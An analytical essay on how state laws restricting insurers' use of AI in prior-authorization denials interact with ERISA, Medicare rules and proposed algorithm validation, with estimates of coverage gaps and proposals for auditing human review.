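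A program's code won't show whether a doctor opened a file before signing a denial, so the power to inspect software is less useful than it sounds. An inspector would also need a log of who opened which files and when. Colorado's audit logs may or may not record this.

Fines deter an insurer only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds what the denial saves. Suppose a state fined an insurer $5,000, Alabama's maximum, for every unlawful denial it found. An insurer that saves $135 by refusing a cheap test would lose money if the state caught more than one in 37 such denials. But an insurer that saves $11,000 by refusing a hospital stay would come out ahead even if the state caught every one, as long as the denials were not overturned. Large insurers can easily absorb state fines, according to *States try to curtail health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results* (Chatlani,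 2025).

### How ERISA divides employer coverage

Congress passed ERISA in 1974, mainly to protect workers' pensions. It also lets a company with workers in many states run one benefit plan under one set of federal rules. Its effect on state insurance laws comes from three clauses, applied in order:

1. ERISA overrides state laws that "relate to" an employee benefit plan. By itself, this would stop states from regulating how employers' health plans review care.
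2. It makes an exception for state laws that regulate insurance. If an employer buys coverage from an insurer, Washington can tell that insurer how to review requests.
3. It forbids states to treat a benefit plan as if it were itself an insurer. If the employer pays the claims, the exception for insurance laws therefore doesn't help the state.

In *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990), the Supreme Court confirmed that a state insurance law could bind employer plans that bought insurance but not those that paid their own claims. A plan that pays its own claims remains exempt even if the employer hires Cigna or UnitedHealthcare to process them, because the employer still bears the cost of the claims.

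This exemption mattered much less at first. Only about 6% of plans were self-insured in 1974, according to Roosevelt Forward's *How a 1974 Law Made AI-Powered Insurance Denials All But Impossible* (2025).

ERISA also limits what patients can win in court, even in fully insured employer plans. Many states let policyholders sue an insurer that behaved unreasonably for "bad faith" and recover more than the unpaid benefit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that ERISA displaces such claims (Schwarcz 2026, *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI*). A worker who wins under ERISA gets the benefit she was owed, but no damages for how the insurer handled her claim. So a worker in a fully insured plan in Washington has a right to a proper clinical review but depends largely on the state to enforce it.

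### How many people the laws miss

Employer plans cover almost 157 million people under 65, and 71% of covered workers are in self-insured plans, according to KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026). If the same share applies to workers' families, about 111 million people are in self-insured plans. *Employer-sponsored health insurance family premiums now average over $28,000* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives a total of 70.4 million covered workers, so about 50 million of the people in self-insured plans are workers.

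That estimate needs two corrections, the first of which raises it. Many small firms have "level-funded" plans, in which the employer pays claims up to a limit and buys insurance against the rest. ERISA generally treats these plans as self-insured, but the 71% figure appears to leave many of them out. At firms with fewer than 200 workers, KFF puts 25% of covered workers in self-insured plans and 38% in level-funded ones, so its self-insured count can't include everyone in a level-funded plan. Counting the missing workers and their families would add between 5 and 14 million people.

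The other correction lowers the estimate, because ERISA does not cover plans that state and local governments provide for their employees. Those governments employ about one worker in eight and cover a larger share of their staff than private firms do, so I subtract roughly 15% for these plans. That leaves about 100 million people whom state limits could not protect even if every state passed them.

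The 14 states have a little over 40% of the country's population, so perhaps 45 million people live in a state that limits insurers' AI but are in an employer plan that the limits can't cover. State laws also generally don't cover the nearly 70 million people on Medicare.

States regulate fully insured employer plans, which cover tens of millions of people. Some accounts therefore exaggerate how many people state laws leave out. Chatlani, for example, wrote that the laws do not apply to the 156 million people with employer coverage.

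### One refusal under four kinds of coverage

Suppose four patients in Seattle need the same steroid injection for back pain. In each case, a computer program misreads the fax, finds no record of physical therapy and recommends denial. A clinician agrees after ten seconds. The first patient has a fully insured plan, the second has a self-insured plan and the third has Medicare Advantage. The fourth has traditional Medicare, where a WISeR contractor reviews the request.

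| | Fully insured plan | Self-insured plan | Medicare Advantage | WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on the first refusal | A clinician must consider the patient's history | No explicit rule that a clinician must decide | A clinician must review it, and the plan must consider individual circumstances | A clinician must review it |
| Is the ten-second refusal legal? | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
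| What can happen before treatment | Appeal to the insurer, then external review | Appeal to the plan, then external review | Appeal to the plan, then outside review | The doctor can resubmit, but the patient cannot appeal yet |
| Who can act against the company | State insurance commissioner | Department of Labor | CMS | CMS |

Patients in self-insured plans have some protection. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of denied claims, and when a patient appeals a medical denial, federal rules require the plan to consult a health professional who had no part in the first decision. But the Department of Labor has not explained what "full and fair" means when software is involved, according to KFF. The department has sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, over bulk denials, so it evidently thinks the existing rules forbid some bulk denials.

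ERISA also requires employers to act in their workers' interest and to monitor the companies they hire. Few employers seem able to check how those companies review care. Among firms with at least 200 workers, 21% told KFF they did not know whether prior authorization in their largest plan covered more services than a year earlier. According to KFF, patients have so far not succeeded in suing employers for breaching these duties in their health plans.

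Medicare Advantage patients have the best appeal process because their case goes automatically to an outside reviewer if the plan upholds its refusal. Patients with private coverage must ask for external review. WISeR patients have the worst process because they can't appeal before treatment.

### Regulating the software instead of the plan

Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, thinks states can close much of this gap. She has argued for safety checks before insurers use AI to approve, deny or shorten care, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care*. Her article, due in the *Michigan Law Review* in 2027, proposes a model state law, the Algorithm Validation Act. Monahan (2026) reviews it favorably in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*.

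Under the proposal, companies could not supply a coverage algorithm until a state office had checked that it works, much as the Food and Drug Administration checks high-risk medical devices. The office would employ data scientists, statisticians, health researchers and civil rights lawyers, and would keep monitoring the algorithm once it was in use. Companies would have to disclose enough information for patients to appeal, and people could sue over violations.

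Oliva hopes to avoid ERISA by placing the duties on the vendor. States can enforce general laws that affect benefit plans only indirectly. For example, they regulate pharmacies that fill prescriptions for self-insured plans, and nobody seriously argues that ERISA forbids this. Oliva says regulating software is no different, but she accepts that courts could disagree.

Each side has a good Supreme Court precedent. In *Rutledge v. PCMA* (2020), the court upheld an Arkansas law on what pharmacy benefit managers pay pharmacies, although the law could raise costs for self-insured plans. That supports Oliva, since Arkansas regulated a contractor and left the plans free to choose their benefits. But in *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016), the court stopped Vermont from collecting claims data on a self-insured plan, even though the state had demanded the data from the contractor that processed the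 claims.

An algorithm law that determines which tools a plan may use to decide claims looks closer to the Vermont case, because deciding claims is central to running a benefit plan. A law that only makes bad tools harder to sell looks closer to the Arkansas case. Oliva's proposal does some of both, so its chances are hard to judge.

Oliva thinks the law would still cover government and church plans, Medicaid managed care, Medicare Advantage and fully insured plans if courts rejected her argument for self-insured plans. She may be too optimistic about Medicare Advantage. Congress has separately overridden most state laws on Medicare Advantage plans, apart from licensing and solvency rules, and a judge relied on federal preemption to dismiss several of the state-law claims against UnitedHealth.

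Regulating vendors could let states avoid ERISA, but it could also bring their rules into conflict with a new federal AI law, a problem that most of the insurer laws don't have. The June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have barred states from regulating AI development. Requiring a vendor to validate its model before release is much closer to regulating development than requiring a doctor to read a file.

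Validating these programs would also be difficult in practice. The office would need to know which past requests deserved approval, and insurers' old decisions don't reliably show that. Vendors update software often, so the office would have to decide which changes require a new review. Even if a forecast like nH Predict's passed every accuracy test, an insurer could still cause harm by using the predicted number of days as a cut-off.

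Monahan is right that the proposal would be better than no check, and Oliva answers the charge that it would stifle innovation well. She writes that if the cost of validation keeps a clinically unsound program off the market, the law has succeeded. For self-insured plans, though, Congress or the Department of Labor could act with much less legal risk.

### How much review is enough?

Schwarcz, the law professor, complained in February that state bills don't define a human sign-off. In his July essay, he adds that the state laws don't specify how long a reviewer must spend, what she must read, whether she can disagree with the software without being punished, or how anyone would check these things. He makes the same complaint about the federal rule for Medicare Advantage, which he thinks Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim might technically satisfy.

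He is too harsh about what the reviewer must read, given California's and Washington's rules. He is right about time and proof. He is also right about reviewers' freedom to disagree, except that Nebraska limits reviewers' incentives.

His deeper objection is that meaningful review takes place in the reviewer's mind, where regulators cannot observe it. A state can only regulate outward signs of review, and insurers can produce those signs without reviewing meaningfully. If the law sets a ten-minute minimum, requires reviewers to open the file or requires written reasons, they can wait out the time, open the file without reading it or have generative AI write the reasons.

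The program's answer can sway even an honest reviewer, because she sees it before forming her own. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Agreeing with the program is also easier, since a reviewer who overrides it has to find reasons, often write them down and take the blame if she is wrong.

Schwarcz wants courts to treat heavily automated denials as evidence of bad faith. Judges could see in discovery how an insurer actually works and develop standards case by case, starting with the most blatant examples. This approach seems sensible, but because of ERISA it would do little for people with coverage through a private employer.

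### When clinicians see the program's answer first

Experiments on doctors suggest that Schwarcz is right to worry. In a 2023 study in *Radiology* by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made 12 of the suggestions wrong in the main set of 40 mammograms. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

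In a *JAMA* study the same year, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave nine written cases of patients with breathing failure to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Without AI help, they made the right diagnosis 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate AI model raised that by about 3 percentage points, but a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Showing clinicians which part of the X-ray the biased model had relied on did not significantly help.

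Insurers' reviewers might do worse than these clinicians, who had no quotas and whose employers didn't save money when they agreed with the AI. But many insurance questions are easier than reading a mammogram. A reviewer who reads as far as page 30 of the file will see that the patient had physical therapy, whatever the program recommended. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on insurers' reviewers, which is a serious gap because 14 states now have laws that largely depend on them.

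### Learning from wrongful denials

Software can also repeat reviewers' mistakes. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) warns that a program trained on an insurer's past decisions may treat every old denial as correct. The brief summarizes an article the Stanford team published in *Health Affairs* in January.

Suppose an insurer trains a program on 1,000 old denials, of which 300 were wrong. At the 2023 rates for Medicare Advantage, patients would appeal 117 of the 1,000 denials and win 96 of those appeals. Even if every win corrected a real mistake and the insurer updated its records, 204 wrongful denials would remain in the data as examples of correct decisions, and the program would learn to repeat them. If the insurer measured accuracy by how often the program matched past decisions, repeating the mistakes would improve its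 score.

Michelle Mello, the lead researcher, told KFF Health News that AI could "replicate a bad human system". She also said the team found benefits. Most requests deserve approval, so software that handles the clear ones could cut delays and leave reviewers more time for the rest.

A program that only summarizes a file can also affect the result, because the facts it includes may suggest an answer before the reviewer has looked at the records. Mello and colleagues therefore want insurers to attest that a medical professional judges complex requests without an AI summary or a recommended denial. This would directly address anchoring, but it would also remove tools that help reviewers find the relevant page. A better rule might allow software to point to evidence but not to characterize it. That rule would still fail in the Seattle example, because a program that misread the fax couldn't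 direct the reviewer to page 30.

### What ten minutes per denial would cost

Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials in two months of 2022. At ten minutes each, the same denials would take 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full time for those two months. Ten minutes is a reasonable estimate, given that UnitedHealthcare heard in 2021 that one tool saved its reviewers six to ten minutes per request.

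If a company doctor costs $150 an hour, ten minutes of review costs $25, or $7.5 million for all 300,000 denials. Cigna expected to save about $135 each time it refused the test for nerve damage, so even with ten minutes of review, the denials would have saved it money.

The traditional review by a nurse and a doctor cost much more. At $200 per denial, Cigna would have lost money by refusing the nerve test.

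A strict review rule could therefore protect patients even if the reviewers were not very good at spotting mistakes, because insurers would stop issuing denials that cost more to review than they save. The effect would be limited to cheap care, since a $200 review would hardly deter an insurer that could save $11,000 on a hospital stay.

### Telling a review from a signature

Time records work much better for catching bad reviews than for certifying good ones. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds has not read 50 files, but one who spends twelve minutes on a file may not have reviewed it properly either. A state could require insurers to log when each reviewer opened the record and when she decided, and the state could then investigate the fastest decisions. It should avoid setting a minimum time, since insurers would then know exactly how long to wait.

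The rate at which reviewers overrule the software is harder to interpret. If they accept 99% of recommended denials, the program may be excellent or the reviewers may not be checking its recommendations carefully. An insurer could find out by adding test cases to the queue in which the program recommends denying care that independent doctors have found should be approved. Airports test their luggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays. None of the state laws described here requires such tests.

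States could also adapt a proposal for government agencies from *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2019). An agency that uses an algorithm would have people decide a random group of cases by hand and compare the results. At an insurer, the people reviewing those cases would not see the program's recommendation.

Suppose an insurer gets 100,000 requests and randomly selects 2,000 to be reviewed without the software. If reviewers deny 5% of those and 8% of the rest, the software is adding roughly 2,900 denials. Because the selection is random, the insurer can't attribute the difference to the software handling harder cases. Maryland's count of AI denials doesn't include this comparison. Independent doctors would still have to read a sample from both groups to learn which decisions were better.

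Reversals on appeal are a poor substitute for auditing a random sample of denials, because patients choose which denials to appeal. For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department reviewed a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage companies had issued in one week of June 2019. Of the denied requests, 13% met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved. By comparison, around 82% of appeals succeeded in 2023. A state with access to insurers' files could repeat this study every year, and would learn more from it than from most of the notices and certifications that the new laws require.

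Reviewers' incentives may matter more than any of these checks. A reviewer who could lose her job for disagreeing with the program will probably agree with it, however long she spends on the file. Nebraska's ban on rewards for denials is a good start. A stronger law would also ban targets for length of stay and for agreement with the software, and would protect reviewers who overrule it.

### The case against relying on people

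People wrongly refused care long before insurers had machine learning. In the inspector general's report, 18% of the denied payment requests in a second sample met the rules for payment. Most of those mistakes came from manual reviewers who overlooked something, such as a document in the file, or from badly programmed systems.

Outside reviewers often disagree with insurers too. Pennsylvania set up its own review program in January 2024, and in its first year the state overturned half of 517 denials, according to Chatlani. Patients chose which denials to submit, so the 517 are not a fair sample of all denials.

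Human review is also slower than automatic approval, because requests have to wait for a reviewer. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, 93% of doctors said prior authorization had delayed necessary care, and 29% said a delay had led to a serious harm such as a hospital stay, permanent injury or death. Doctors dislike prior authorization, however, and have reason to stress the worst cases.

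Schwarcz concedes that adding a person to a good program can make its decisions less accurate. He cites a 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues that pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better than the person and to improve it when the person was better.

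This is a strong objection to having a person review every decision, but most state laws require a person only for denials. If a reviewer wrongly overrules an accurate program, the insurer pays for care the patient didn't need. That raises premiums slightly, and some unnecessary treatment is harmful, but it is usually a smaller mistake than refusing care the patient needed.

Schwarcz also thinks human review has value apart from accuracy. Decades of research, much of it by the psychologist Tom Tyler, suggest that people accept bad news more readily when someone has heard them out and treated them with respect. A company doctor who only reads a file offers a patient little of this. California's rule that the denial letter must give the treating doctor a direct phone number probably does more, provided someone answers the calls.

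States could also give reviewers more time by reducing what they have to review. Texas tried this in 2021 with a law that exempts doctors from prior authorization if insurers approve at least 90% of their requests. By the end of 2023 only 3% of Texas doctors had earned an exemption, the Texas Medical Association told Chatlani.

The best sign that human review can change results comes from Medicare's trial, WISeR. In early figures from Texas, its reviewing physicians approved more than half of the requests that reached them, even though their employer earned money from refusals. Review can change very little when doctors sign denials in batches, as Cigna's reportedly did.
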